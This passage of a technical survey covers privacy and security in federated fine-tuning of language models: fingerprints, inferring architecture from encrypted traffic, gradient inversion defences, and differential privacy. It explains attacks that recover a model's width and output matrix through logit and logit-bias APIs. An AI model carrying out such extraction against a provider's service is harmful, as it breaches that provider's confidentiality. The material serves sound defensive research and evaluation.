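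Federations create a harder problem because many clients hold copies. If every copy carries the same mark, the owner can recognise a stolen model but can't tell who leaked it. Giving each client a different mark would identify the leaker, but *OML* (2024) warns that someone with several marked copies can find the marks by comparing their outputs. Two dishonest clients would be enough, and according to the paper no existing fingerprinting method can deal with this. Checking for a mark also reveals the prompt used, so whoever runs the copy can remove that mark.

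Neither paper covers federated training or emulators. A mark in the full model might not survive the removal of half its layers, so the owner would have to check every emulator for the mark before sending it out. Detecting theft also requires access to the suspected copy, which the owner won't have if a client uses the stolen model only on its own premises.

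## Leakage of the model's architecture

Clients in ordinary federated training already have the model's architecture, and clients who receive an emulator instead of the full model can see much of it. The architecture is therefore secret mainly from outsiders who watch the network and from clients when the model owner withholds the design. If the federation uses a published model, the only secret is which model it uses.

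Companies guard the details of their models' architecture for commercial and security reasons. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left even the model's size out of its technical report on GPT-4 (Carlini, Paleka et al., *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). A model's width (its hidden dimension d) usually rises with its total number of parameters, so a competitor who learns the width can estimate the model's size. Attackers can also use the architecture to choose their methods. The Activation Inversion Attack, for example, worked far better when the attack model had the same architecture as its target.

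### What encrypted traffic shows

Traffic fingerprinting infers what someone is doing from the pattern of their encrypted messages. Even with encryption, an observer can see roughly how many bytes a client sends and receives, and when. The size of a client's upload depends on the number of trained parameters, and the pause between downloading the shared model and uploading the update depends on how much computation the model needs.

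For LoRA, the size is easy to calculate. Each adapted d × d matrix adds 2dr numbers to the update, where r is the rank. If a model has L layers, with m adapted matrices in each, and every number takes s bytes, the update takes up

2 × d × r × m × L × s bytes

With d = 4,096, 32 layers, two adapted matrices per layer, rank 16 and two bytes per number, this comes to 16.8 MB. Several other designs give exactly the same size. The last column of the table is a rough count of the weights in the full model's layers, based on the rule of thumb 12Ld².

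| Hidden dimension | Layers | Adapted matrices per layer | Rank | Bytes per number | Update | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16.8 MB | 6.4 billion |
| 4,096 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16.8 MB | 6.4 billion |
| 4,096 | 32 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16.8 MB | 6.4 billion |
| 2,048 | 16 | 2 | 64 | 2 | 16.8 MB | 0.8 billion |
| 8,192 | 64 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16.8 MB | 51.5 billion |

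An outsider therefore can't tell from the size alone whether the model has one billion parameters or fifty billion, but can rule out some designs. For example, a model with d = 5,120 and 40 layers cannot produce exactly this size at any whole-number rank. Rank 10 comes within 3%, however, and message headers or compression could hide a difference that small.

Full updates reveal more than LoRA updates, because their size depends only on the number of parameters and the precision. An outsider who sees 16 GB per update can guess that the model has 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. With LoRA, the outsider could try to estimate the model's size from the quiet period while the client trains, since the client has to run the frozen layers too, and 50 billion parameters take much longer to run than one billion. But the outsider would also need some idea of the client's hardware and how much text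 it trains on.

### Tests on federated traffic

Md Nahid Hasan Shuvo and Moinul Hossain of George Mason University worked on all three studies described here. They tried to identify a model's broad family: convolutional networks (CNNs), which are common for images; recurrent networks (RNNs), which process sequences one step at a time; and, in the latest study, transformers.

In the first study, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) ran the server and clients on a single PC and recorded the packets passing between them. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) then used real Wi-Fi with three different client devices and captured traffic at the access point.

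An outsider on a 5G network can't see individual packets, but the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that tell each device when and how much it may send or receive. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) decoded these messages with a radio receiver. Devices get new temporary identifiers when they reconnect, so it first had to work out which identifiers belonged to the same device. In a ten-minute recording, it matched all eight identifiers to the right three devices.

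The next table compares the studies. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 1 as the best.

| Study | Testbed | Classifier | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain, June 2025 | One PC, simulated clients | Random forest; two others for comparison | Custom CNNs and RNNs | 100% of 23 recordings; 95.7% with each of the others |
| *FLARE*, December 2025 | Wi-Fi, three devices | Two random forests, combined by a third classifier | CNNs such as ResNet18 and DenseNet; five kinds of RNN | F1 of 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs |
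| *FLINT*, July 2026 | 5G, three devices | Three classifiers, combined by a fourth | CNNs, RNNs and transformers | Average F1 of 0.93 |

The perfect score in the first study is weak evidence because the classifier was trained on only 16 recordings, and Shuvo and Hossain say that it probably overfitted. In both 2025 studies, the CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences such as sunspot counts or sensor readings, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the task as much as the architecture.

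The outsider's classifier also performs worse on unfamiliar inputs. FLARE's F1 fell to about 0.91 for CNNs and 0.88 for RNNs when the architectures were not in its training data. FLINT labelled only 11% of unfamiliar traffic as unknown and assigned the rest to one of the three families. An outsider who doesn't already know that a device is training one of these models would therefore get many false identifications.

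None of the studies lists a foundation model among its candidates. FLINT includes transformers but doesn't specify which ones. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so an outsider who learned only the family would know very little about a particular model. The outsider would want the width, depth or exact model, and even FLARE had difficulty telling one CNN from another.

Some evidence suggests that traffic can reveal finer details. In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang (2024) reconstructed, with more than 90% accuracy, the settings that define a model's architecture. However, they attacked training in a cloud data centre rather than a federation, and they combined network traffic with software readings of power use, which an outsider on the network would not have.

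### Does fingerprinting help an attacker?

FLARE tested this by slowing down clients' connections. When the attacker correctly identified a CNN and limited one client's bandwidth to match, training took 109% longer to reach its target accuracy. When the attacker mistook the CNN for an RNN and chose the limit accordingly, training took only 0.1% longer.

In the FLINT study, jamming one client's signal lengthened a CNN training round from 44 to 243 seconds. This is less convincing as a use of fingerprinting, because the server waited for every client, so jamming any of them would have delayed the round regardless of the model being trained.

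### Padding and fixed schedules

The obvious defence is padding, which adds meaningless bytes to updates so that they all look the same size. In the FLINT experiments, clients compressed their updates where possible and padded them to 5 or 10 MB. This increased traffic by 14% to 89%, but the classifier still identified 79.8% of the samples correctly.

Oddly, the classifier never identified CNNs padded to 5 MB but identified 85% of those padded to 10 MB. It identified every RNN at both sizes. The researchers report no padding results for transformers. They conclude that a defence must also hide the timing of rounds, which padding leaves visible.

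Clients could upload at fixed times, even if they finish early, and send dummy traffic in between. None of the three studies measured how much overhead this would add or how well it would work. In synchronous training, the server already waits for the slowest client, so a fixed schedule need not add much delay if the clients are similar. The approach would be harder on phones, which have limited batteries and data allowances.

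Padding should be practical for a few hospitals that use LoRA, since sending 100 MB instead of 16.8 MB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about eight seconds instead of just over one. Padding full updates to hide the model's size would add far more traffic, because each update from an 8-billion-parameter model would have to be as large as one from the largest model it was meant to resemble.

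### How output scores reveal the width

A person who can query a model may be able to learn its width without seeing any training traffic. The model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final vector h by an output matrix W:

z = Wh

If the vocabulary has V tokens, z contains V scores but h contains only d numbers, and d is usually much smaller than V. All possible score vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

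Take a model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose rows in W are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). Three final vectors give these scores:

- h = (2,1) gives (2, 1, 3, 1)
- h = (1,3) gives (1, 3, 4, −2)
- h = (0,5) gives (0, 5, 5, −5)

The third set of scores is twice the second minus the first, so it adds no new direction. The number of independent directions stays at two, the model's width, however many more prompts the attacker sends.

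In a real model, rounding errors keep the match from being exact, so the attacker measures how much the scores vary in each direction and looks for the point where the variation drops almost to zero. On Pythia-1.4B, Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 sets of scores to find the model's width of 2,048.

The same data reveals the output matrix W up to an unknown linear transformation. As with the changing shards of a split model, W and WG can produce identical scores for any invertible matrix G if the earlier layers compensate, so an attacker cannot distinguish them by querying the model. LLaMA-7B's output matrix holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the model's parameters.

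### The attack on OpenAI's models

Commercial services did not return scores for the whole vocabulary. In early 2024, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token R that was normally the most likely. If B is the bias and y stands for a returned log-probability, the original difference between token i and R is

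zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary gave a complete set of relative scores for one prompt. The researchers did this for many prompts, with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
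| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high.

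Nobody has extended this attack to the layers below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives one reason, using a toy network in which very different inner layers produce the same outputs. In one example, 87.5% of the numbers in an inner matrix could change without affecting the output scores, because the inputs never used that part of the matrix. The example is much simpler than a real transformer, so it doesn't prove that a transformer's deeper layers are safe.

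### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. According to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let users add a bias. As late as 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* described OpenAI's service as offering both a bias and the top token's log-probability, which is enough for a slower version of the attack.

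If the probabilities are hidden but users can still set a token's bias, an attacker can raise the bias until the model chooses that token, and calculate its relative score from the bias required. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this attack took an average of 3.7 queries per score. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered the complete 512 × 64 output matrix of a small model from its chosen tokens alone, again up to a linear transformation. It also used rounding errors to recover the scores' absolute level, which earlier attacks could not determine. Subtracting the largest score before adding the bias hid that level in its tests, but an attacker could still recover the differences between scores.

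Even the newer restrictions leave some information exposed. Ellis and colleagues designed an attack, NightVision, that needs only the log-probability of each generated token. It sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and unrelated alphabets, so that the model's answers vary widely. After enough repetitions, many of the same tokens have appeared in answers to different prompts, and the attacker can analyse their log-probabilities as before.

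On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exact for four models. Ellis and colleagues also used the time a model took to start answering long prompts to estimate its depth and number of parameters. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the attacker knew the width.

The attack is also expensive. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. A competitor might pay that for an exact answer, but probably not for a rough estimate. This attack used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the one by Carlini and colleagues would need.

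### When a federation exposes its scores

Clients that hold the whole model or an emulator already have the output matrix, so they learn nothing new from this attack. The risk is greater when the owner keeps the whole model and returns scores to clients during training, or when outsiders can query the finished model.

This leakage also arises in federated distillation, where participants exchange their models' output scores on shared texts instead of weights. Companies with different private architectures can then train together, but the server may receive complete score vectors without needing a logit bias. Each position in a text supplies one vector, so a few thousand tokens of varied text could be enough to reveal a width of 4,096.

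Adding noise to the scores may not hide the width. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the scores made the recovered matrix much less accurate, but the attack still found the correct width of 64. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding false dimensions to the output layer instead, and show how this could make a GPT-2 model's width appear to be 1,024 rather than 768.

For some tasks, the owner can return fewer scores. If clients need to sort medical notes into ten categories, the owner can send scores for only those ten labels. The client still gets everything it needs for the task, and the ten scores can reveal at most ten dimensions, no matter how many notes the client submits.

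## Changing updates without a formal guarantee

A client can try to protect its data by altering its update before sending it. It can drop some of the numbers, round them, leave out parts of the gradient or add noise. These methods need little computation and no cryptography or special hardware. But none has a proof that bounds how much the whole update reveals, so the evidence for each method is that certain attacks have failed against it.

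### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose clients reversed the sign of every number in their gradients. Most published attacks would fail, but an attacker who knew about the change could undo it at once. A useful test therefore assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it. Assuming this knowledge is realistic in a federation, where the server often supplies the clients' software.

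An attacker who knows the defence can also compute gradients on public text, apply the defence to them and train a model to recover the text from the results. *Learning to Invert* (2022) trained a model to reconstruct examples directly from gradients. This attack worked against pruning, sign compression and added noise, on images and text. Pruning and compression had stopped older attacks, which search for data that produces a matching gradient, so the paper warns that testing only against those attacks can give "a false sense of security".

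### Dropping the small entries

Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero. The inventors of gradient inversion proposed it as a defence in 2019, reporting that pruning more than 70% of the entries made their reconstructed images unrecognisable. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) warned that this threshold was based on weak attacks and might not hold against stronger ones.

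It did not hold for text. Feng and colleagues tested pruning on BERT with dropout on and the embedding table frozen. The results table gives ROUGE-1 for the better version of LAMP and for one version of their own attack, GRAB. The last column scores the trained classifier, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Without pruning, the classifier scored 0.77.

| Entries pruned | LAMP | GRAB | Classifier score |
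|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Pruning ruined the classifier before it stopped GRAB. Two other versions of GRAB scored below 0.01 at every pruning level, so a defender who had tested pruning against only those would have thought it worked.

Pruning leaves the strongest part of the signal in the update. BERT has 110 million weights, so even if 99% of the entries are pruned, the client still sends about a million numbers computed from a few short sentences. The attacker can also see which entries are zero and compare only the others.

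### Rounding

Rounding removes the fine detail of each number but keeps its approximate size and sign. Rounding to 16 bits stopped DAGER on Gemma but barely affected TIGER. Kalikman and colleagues found that it lowered TIGER's score on an encoder only from 0.72 to 0.66.

Sign compression goes further and keeps only the sign of each entry. That still leaves one bit per weight, or about 14 MB for BERT, which is far more than the text in a batch. *Learning to Invert* showed that an attacker can use these signs.

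### Withholding part of the gradient

Freezing the embedding table removes the word list that FILM depends on, but DAGER, GRAB and TIGER can work from the other layers' gradients.

A client could also withhold the first layer's gradient. This should stop the published adapter attack that uses only the embedding and first-layer gradients, and it would remove DAGER's first stage. But the attacker knows the first layer's weights, so it could run every vocabulary entry through that layer and check the results against the second layer's gradient. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take about 32 million checks instead of about 20,000. The attack would be much slower but still feasible against a decoder. TIGER already combines evidence from 15 layers, so withholding one layer's gradient should weaken it less.

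### Larger batches and more local steps

A larger batch makes it harder to tell which words belong to which sentence, but the words remain in the sum. GRAB still scored 0.54 on batches of 32 sentences when the attacker didn't know their labels or exact lengths. Even batches whose token count exceeds the hidden dimension don't fully stop the attacks that subtract one sentence at a time.

Extra local steps hide the intermediate weights, but they protect well only if each step uses new data. Clients also usually send more than one update, so a client that trains on the same records every round gives the attacker several different sums of them. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks exploit leakage that builds up over many rounds.

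### The three channels that AEGIS masks

*AEGIS* (August 2026) tries to mask every part of the gradient that DAGER could use. It identifies three such parts, which it calls channels, and treats each differently.

The first channel is the attention matrices' gradients, whose span DAGER checks. AEGIS freezes these matrices, so the client has no gradients to send for them. The model still processes text with its pre-trained attention weights.

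The second channel is the embedding table's gradient, whose non-zero rows list the words. AEGIS adds noise to every row and shrinks the real rows:

- for a word in the batch, new row = 0.3 × real row + noise
- for any other word, new row = noise

Each number in the noise has a standard deviation equal to m, the average length of the real rows. In GPT-2, where a row has 768 numbers, the noise vector has a length of about √768 × m, or 28m. What remains of a typical real row is only 0.3m long, so the rows of used and unused words have almost the same length.

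The third channel is the gradient of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. The network's first matrix also receives one vector per token, so an attacker without the attention gradients can run the span check on this gradient instead. Freezing the network would hurt learning too much, so AEGIS adds noise to its gradient. The strongest setting replaces the gradient entirely with noise eight times as large as the gradient's average entry.

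*AEGIS* proves that the attention gradients are zero and that no embedding row stays empty. These proofs cover only those two signals and do not bound how much the rest of the update reveals.

### How much AEGIS reduced recovery

The paper's headline result is that AEGIS reduced DAGER's ROUGE-1 from at least 0.87 to at most 0.005 across eleven models and six datasets, but its detailed results for the nine decoders show higher scores under AEGIS, from 0.02 to 0.09. The difference is small in practice, because DAGER recovered no word pairs from the original text and the examples of its output are strings of unrelated words. Some undefended scores were also below 0.87, such as 0.42 for LLaMA-2-13B on one dataset.

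Tests of each part alone and in combination support masking several channels at once. On GPT-2, freezing attention alone cut DAGER's score from 1.00 to 0.51, and adding noise to the embedding gradient alone left it at 1.00. Doing both cut it to 0.03.

Adding noise to the embedding table and the small networks also cut the score to 0.03. This is harder to explain, because DAGER needs only the attention gradients, and those were intact. The test code may mask more than the paper describes, or the attack may have failed for some other reason.

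AEGIS did much better than pruning and Soteria in the same tests. With 99% of the entries pruned, DAGER still scored above 0.39 on GPT-2, though only 0.11 on LLaMA-2-7B with Wikipedia text. Soteria, a defence designed for image models, prunes the entries that reveal most about the model's internal representation of the input. On GPT-2, it left DAGER's score at about 1.0 and roughly doubled perplexity, although *CENSOR* (2025) describes Soteria as robust and harmless to training.

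### The effect on accuracy and training time

Training slowed modestly, with each step taking 10% longer on GPT-2 and 22% longer on LLaMA-2-7B. Memory use fell by 10% to 24% and updates were 23% to 32% smaller, because clients neither compute nor send gradients for the frozen matrices.

With the defence, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 26.0 to 25.6 for GPT-2 and from 25.7 to 22.1 for GPT2-XL. Most of the improvement for GPT2-XL came from freezing attention, which alone lowered perplexity to 22.9. Freezing can prevent overfitting, so the defence looks better compared with full fine-tuning than it would compared with training with attention frozen and no noise. Perplexity clearly worsened in at least one case, rising from 9.4 to 13.3 for the smaller BERT on news articles.

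The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. *AEGIS* reports that classification accuracy was at least as good with the defence as without it. On film reviews, for example, GPT-2 scored 68% with AEGIS and 54% without it. But 54% is close to chance for two labels, and it is the same as the model's score before fine-tuning. Undefended training also left accuracy unchanged for most of the other models on all three classification datasets. These baselines learned too little to show whether the defence interferes with learning.

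### Was AEGIS tested adaptively?

In the main tests, the attacker doesn't know which defence the client uses. The researchers also ran adaptive tests, applying DAGER to the gradient of the small networks. With only the first two channels masked, this attack scored 0.27 on GPT-2 and 0.29 on GPT2-XL. Also masking the third channel cut the score to 0.04 on GPT2-XL but left it at 0.27 on GPT-2, where the attacker still recovered about a quarter of the words.

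That version of AEGIS kept 30% of the real gradient for the small networks. A second set of tests used the strongest setting, which keeps none of it, and the same attack scored at most 0.03 on both models. But clients then update the small networks with pure noise, while attention stays frozen. The perplexity results reported with the first adaptive test come from the milder setting, so they don't show that a model can learn well under the strongest one.

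GRAB, an attack published two years before AEGIS, also still partly works against it. On GPT-2, GRAB's ROUGE-1 fell from 0.66 to 0.28 on film reviews and from 0.53 to 0.46 on Wikipedia text, but rose from 0.39 to 0.53 on dialogues. Each average covers only a few sentences, so the rise may be due to chance. *AEGIS* attributes the remaining leak to the way GRAB matches gradients, but an attack can match only what the client sends, so some part of the update must still depend on the text. One possible source is the 30% of the embedding gradient that AEGIS keeps for learning.

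*AEGIS* lists several other attacks as untested, including ones that filter out the noise or average it over repeated rounds. It also did not test TIGER, clients that take several local steps, or a server that alters the model. Since TIGER reads the attention gradients, an attacker would first have to adapt it to the small networks, but its tolerance of noise might then give it an advantage over DAGER.

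### Replacing the words before training

GHOST changes the text instead of the gradient (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*). It replaces each token with another whose embedding is close but whose meaning is different. The client first discards candidates too closely related to the original, such as another form of the same verb. From the rest, it picks the combination that changes the model's activations least, so that training on the altered text resembles training on the original.

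An attacker can still reconstruct the altered text, but GHOST removes the link between that text and the original words. In tests on 21 models, the strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.92, which Feng and colleagues describe as comparable to training on the original text.

They also tested the method against attackers with complete knowledge of it and its settings, and report that it remained highly effective. This is a better test than most of these defences have had, but the designers ran it themselves. An attacker could list the originals that each substitute might stand for and use a language model to choose among them. Other researchers broke InstaHide, an older method that disguised data by mixing training examples together.

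The substitute words must preserve enough of the content for the model to learn the task, so an attacker may still be able to infer what a record is about. *AEGIS* makes a weaker objection, that replacing words leaves the small networks' gradients open to an adaptive attacker. This seems mistaken for GHOST, because a client that trains on altered text computes all its gradients from that text.

The table compares the methods. Recovery figures are ROUGE-1 unless marked otherwise.

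| Method | Signal removed | Best measured protection | Cost to model quality | Tested adaptively? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 99% of entries | Small entries | DAGER at 0.11 on LLaMA-2-7B, but GRAB at 0.67 on BERT | Classifier score fell from 0.77 to 0.45 | Yes, and broken |
| 16-bit rounding | Fine detail | DAGER at 0, but TIGER at 0.95 | Not measured in these tests | Yes, and TIGER got past it |
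| Sign compression | Size of each entry | Stopped older search attacks | Small | Yes, and broken |
| Freezing the embedding table | The word list | Removes the list FILM needs | Perplexity rose from 11.40 to 11.48 in fine-tuning | Yes, and broken by DAGER and GRAB |
| Batches of 32 sentences | Separation between sentences | GRAB fell from 0.88 to 0.55 | Not measured | Partly |
| More local steps on the same data | Intermediate weights | DAGER at 0.84 with a high learning rate | Not measured | Partly |
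| Soteria | Entries tied to the internal representation | None against DAGER on GPT-2 | Perplexity roughly doubled | Not for text |
| AEGIS | Attention gradients, the word list and the small networks' span | DAGER at 0.02–0.09 on decoders, but GRAB at 0.28–0.53 | Perplexity mostly unchanged or better; accuracy unclear | Partly; a redirected DAGER scored 0.27 at the milder setting |
| GHOST | Link to the original words | Under 2% of tokens recovered | Small, according to its designers | Yes, by its designers |

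## Differential privacy and its cost to model quality

Pruning seemed to protect gradients until researchers built stronger attacks, and the same could happen to AEGIS or GHOST. Differential privacy (DP) instead provably limits how much one record, or one client's whole dataset, can change the result of training. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones, but it requires adding random noise, which makes the model worse.

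### What epsilon and delta promise

Because a private training procedure M uses random noise, the same dataset D can lead to many different models. Let D′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. Some other papers replace a record instead.

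Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on the record of a patient called Maria, and S is the set of all models that would reveal her diagnosis. Without her record, training might still produce such a model with probability 1%, perhaps because the diagnosis is easy to guess. With her record and ε = 1, the probability is at most 2.7% plus δ.

The same factor limits how sure an attacker can become that a particular person's record was in the data. Ignoring δ, the table gives the highest possible confidence after seeing the model for attackers who started out 1% or 50% sure.

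| ε | e^ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These are upper limits, and most real attacks fall well short of them, though attacks using the tampered models that Feng and Tramèr built came close. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, treats an ε of 1 or less as strong protection.

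The other number, δ, allows for a small chance of failure. A procedure that published each record in full with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001. On a million records it would publish about ten, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Further computation on a model trained with differential privacy can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. But the guarantee doesn't cover what the model learns from other people's records. If thousands of records show that a drug causes liver damage, the model can apply that to a patient whether or not her record was in the training data.

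### One record, or everything a client holds

Differential privacy protects whatever counts as one record. In language-model training, a record is often a passage of fixed length, so a patient with 20 notes has at least 20 records. The privacy bound for k records together is kε, so ε = 1 per note could be as weak as ε = 20 for the patient.

Client-level DP is stricter because D′ lacks all of one client's data. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) treats record-level protection as the standard for a few organisations and client-level protection as more suitable for phones. A phone usually holds one person's data, so protecting the client protects the person. If six hospitals trained a model together, client-level DP would require the model to be much the same without any one hospital's data, which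 would give each hospital little reason to join.

Google trains its phone keyboard's language models with client-level guarantees, but the ones described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) have at most 10 million parameters. Most experiments with larger models protect single examples. A patient would probably want a guarantee between these two levels, covering all of their notes at one hospital.

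### Clipping, adding noise and counting rounds

The usual training method is DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. It first limits the length of each example's gradient gᵢ to a chosen value C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The method then adds up the n clipped gradients, adds random noise z, and divides by n:

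g̃ = (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z) / n

Every entry of z comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. An ordinary training step then uses g̃ to update the model. Client-level DP works the same way, except that gᵢ is a client's whole update.

Clipping puts a known limit on each contribution so that the trainer can work out how much noise will hide it. Clipping alone did nothing against the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. Tran and colleagues give the standard formula for the noise level when releasing one result, σ = √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8.

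Each round releases another result computed from the same data, so the trainer has to keep count. The simplest rule, in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), adds up the ε and δ of all rounds. Two hundred rounds at ε = 0.05 then cost ε = 10. A more careful calculation shows that the total usually grows more slowly. Over T rounds, the noise multiplier has to be at least

σ = c × q √(T log(1/δ)) / ε

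where q is the probability that a given record takes part in a round and c is a constant. Four times as many rounds need twice the noise, and so does halving ε. Using a smaller random share of the data in each round needs less noise, because an observer can't tell whether a particular record took part.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Tran and colleagues calculate q by multiplying the chance of choosing a client by the chance of choosing a record for one local batch. If the client trains on several batches before reporting, a record has several chances to be chosen, and the true q is higher. The formula also covers only one training run, but a team that tries four learning rates on private data and keeps the best has used that data four times.

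### Who adds the noise

A trusted server can add the noise once, to the sum of the updates. The noise on the average then has a standard deviation of σC/n per weight. If the clients don't trust the server, each can add its own noise before sending its update. The independent noise partly cancels in the average, but its standard deviation falls only to σC/√n. With C = 1, σ = 1 and 1,000 clients, the standard deviation per weight is 0.032 when the clients add the noise, instead of 0.001 when the server does.

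More clients should improve accuracy even when each adds its own noise, and *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) found higher accuracy with more clients at every ε it tested. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) found that accuracy could fall when a larger share of clients took part in each round, and attributes the drop to accumulated noise. But the noise in the average shrinks as more clients take part, even though the noise in the sum grows. A more likely cause is that sampling a larger share of clients reduces the privacy gained from sampling, so the same ε requires more noise.

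Noise added by the server protects clients from one another and from people who use the finished model, but not from the server itself, which receives their updates before the noise is added and can run DAGER or TIGER on them. Tran and colleagues assume an honest server and aim to stop only attacks on the released model.

Noise added by clients protects them even if the server alters the model, because clipping limits every contribution whatever the weights are. However, the published ε may not be the one that applies to the server. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee against outsiders, who see only the combined model. Against the server, their ε is larger by a factor of √(N/q), where N is the number of clients and q is now the share of clients taking part in each round. Their language tests used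 20 clients and a share of 0.2, so the factor is 10. A budget of ε = 1 against outsiders is therefore ε = 10 against the server, which makes the factor e^ε in the definition about 22,000.

### How the noise grows with the model

Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 can be large in total, because it goes into every weight. For p weights, the length of the noise vector is about √p times the standard deviation per weight, while the average of the clipped updates has length at most C. The table gives the length of the noise for client-level DP with C = 1 and σ = 1, when the server adds the noise once.

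| Clients | Noise per weight | 1 million weights | 100 million weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,944 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 89 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 clients and a million weights, the noise vector is as long as the longest possible update. With 1,000 clients and 100 million weights, it is ten times as long as that update, and with 100,000 clients and a million weights, it is 1% as long. DP therefore reduces model quality much less when updates contain few weights and many clients take part.

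LoRA reduces the total noise by training fewer weights. A rank-16 update to two matrices in each of 32 layers, with d = 4,096, contains 8.4 million numbers. With 1,000 clients, the noise would have a length of 2.9, compared with about 80 for an update to all 6.4 billion weights in those layers. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found that client-level DP harmed full fine-tuning much more than LoRA in tests on Reddit text.

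Training can still work when the noise vector is as long as the update. If the useful part of the update points the same way in every round, it grows 100-fold over 100 rounds, while independent noise grows only tenfold. Much of the noise also falls in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. The lengths of the noise and the update are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accuracy.

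In record-level DP, n is the number of examples in the batch instead of the number of clients. Six hospitals can therefore train with little noise if their combined batch is large and they trust someone to add the noise to the total.

### Why noise multiplies in LoRA

LoRA's correction is a product BA. If both matrices carry noise, the product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B N_A + N_B A + N_B N_A

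where N_B and N_A are the noise in each matrix. Doubling the noise doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one. Take single numbers, with B = 2 and A = 3, so that the correct product is 6:

| Noise in each factor | Noisy product | Error from the middle terms | Error from the last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.51 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 156 | 50 | 100 |

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, estimate the squared size of this error after one training step. If each gradient entry carries noise of standard deviation s, the error is roughly

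η² s² d r (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) + η⁴ s⁴ d² r

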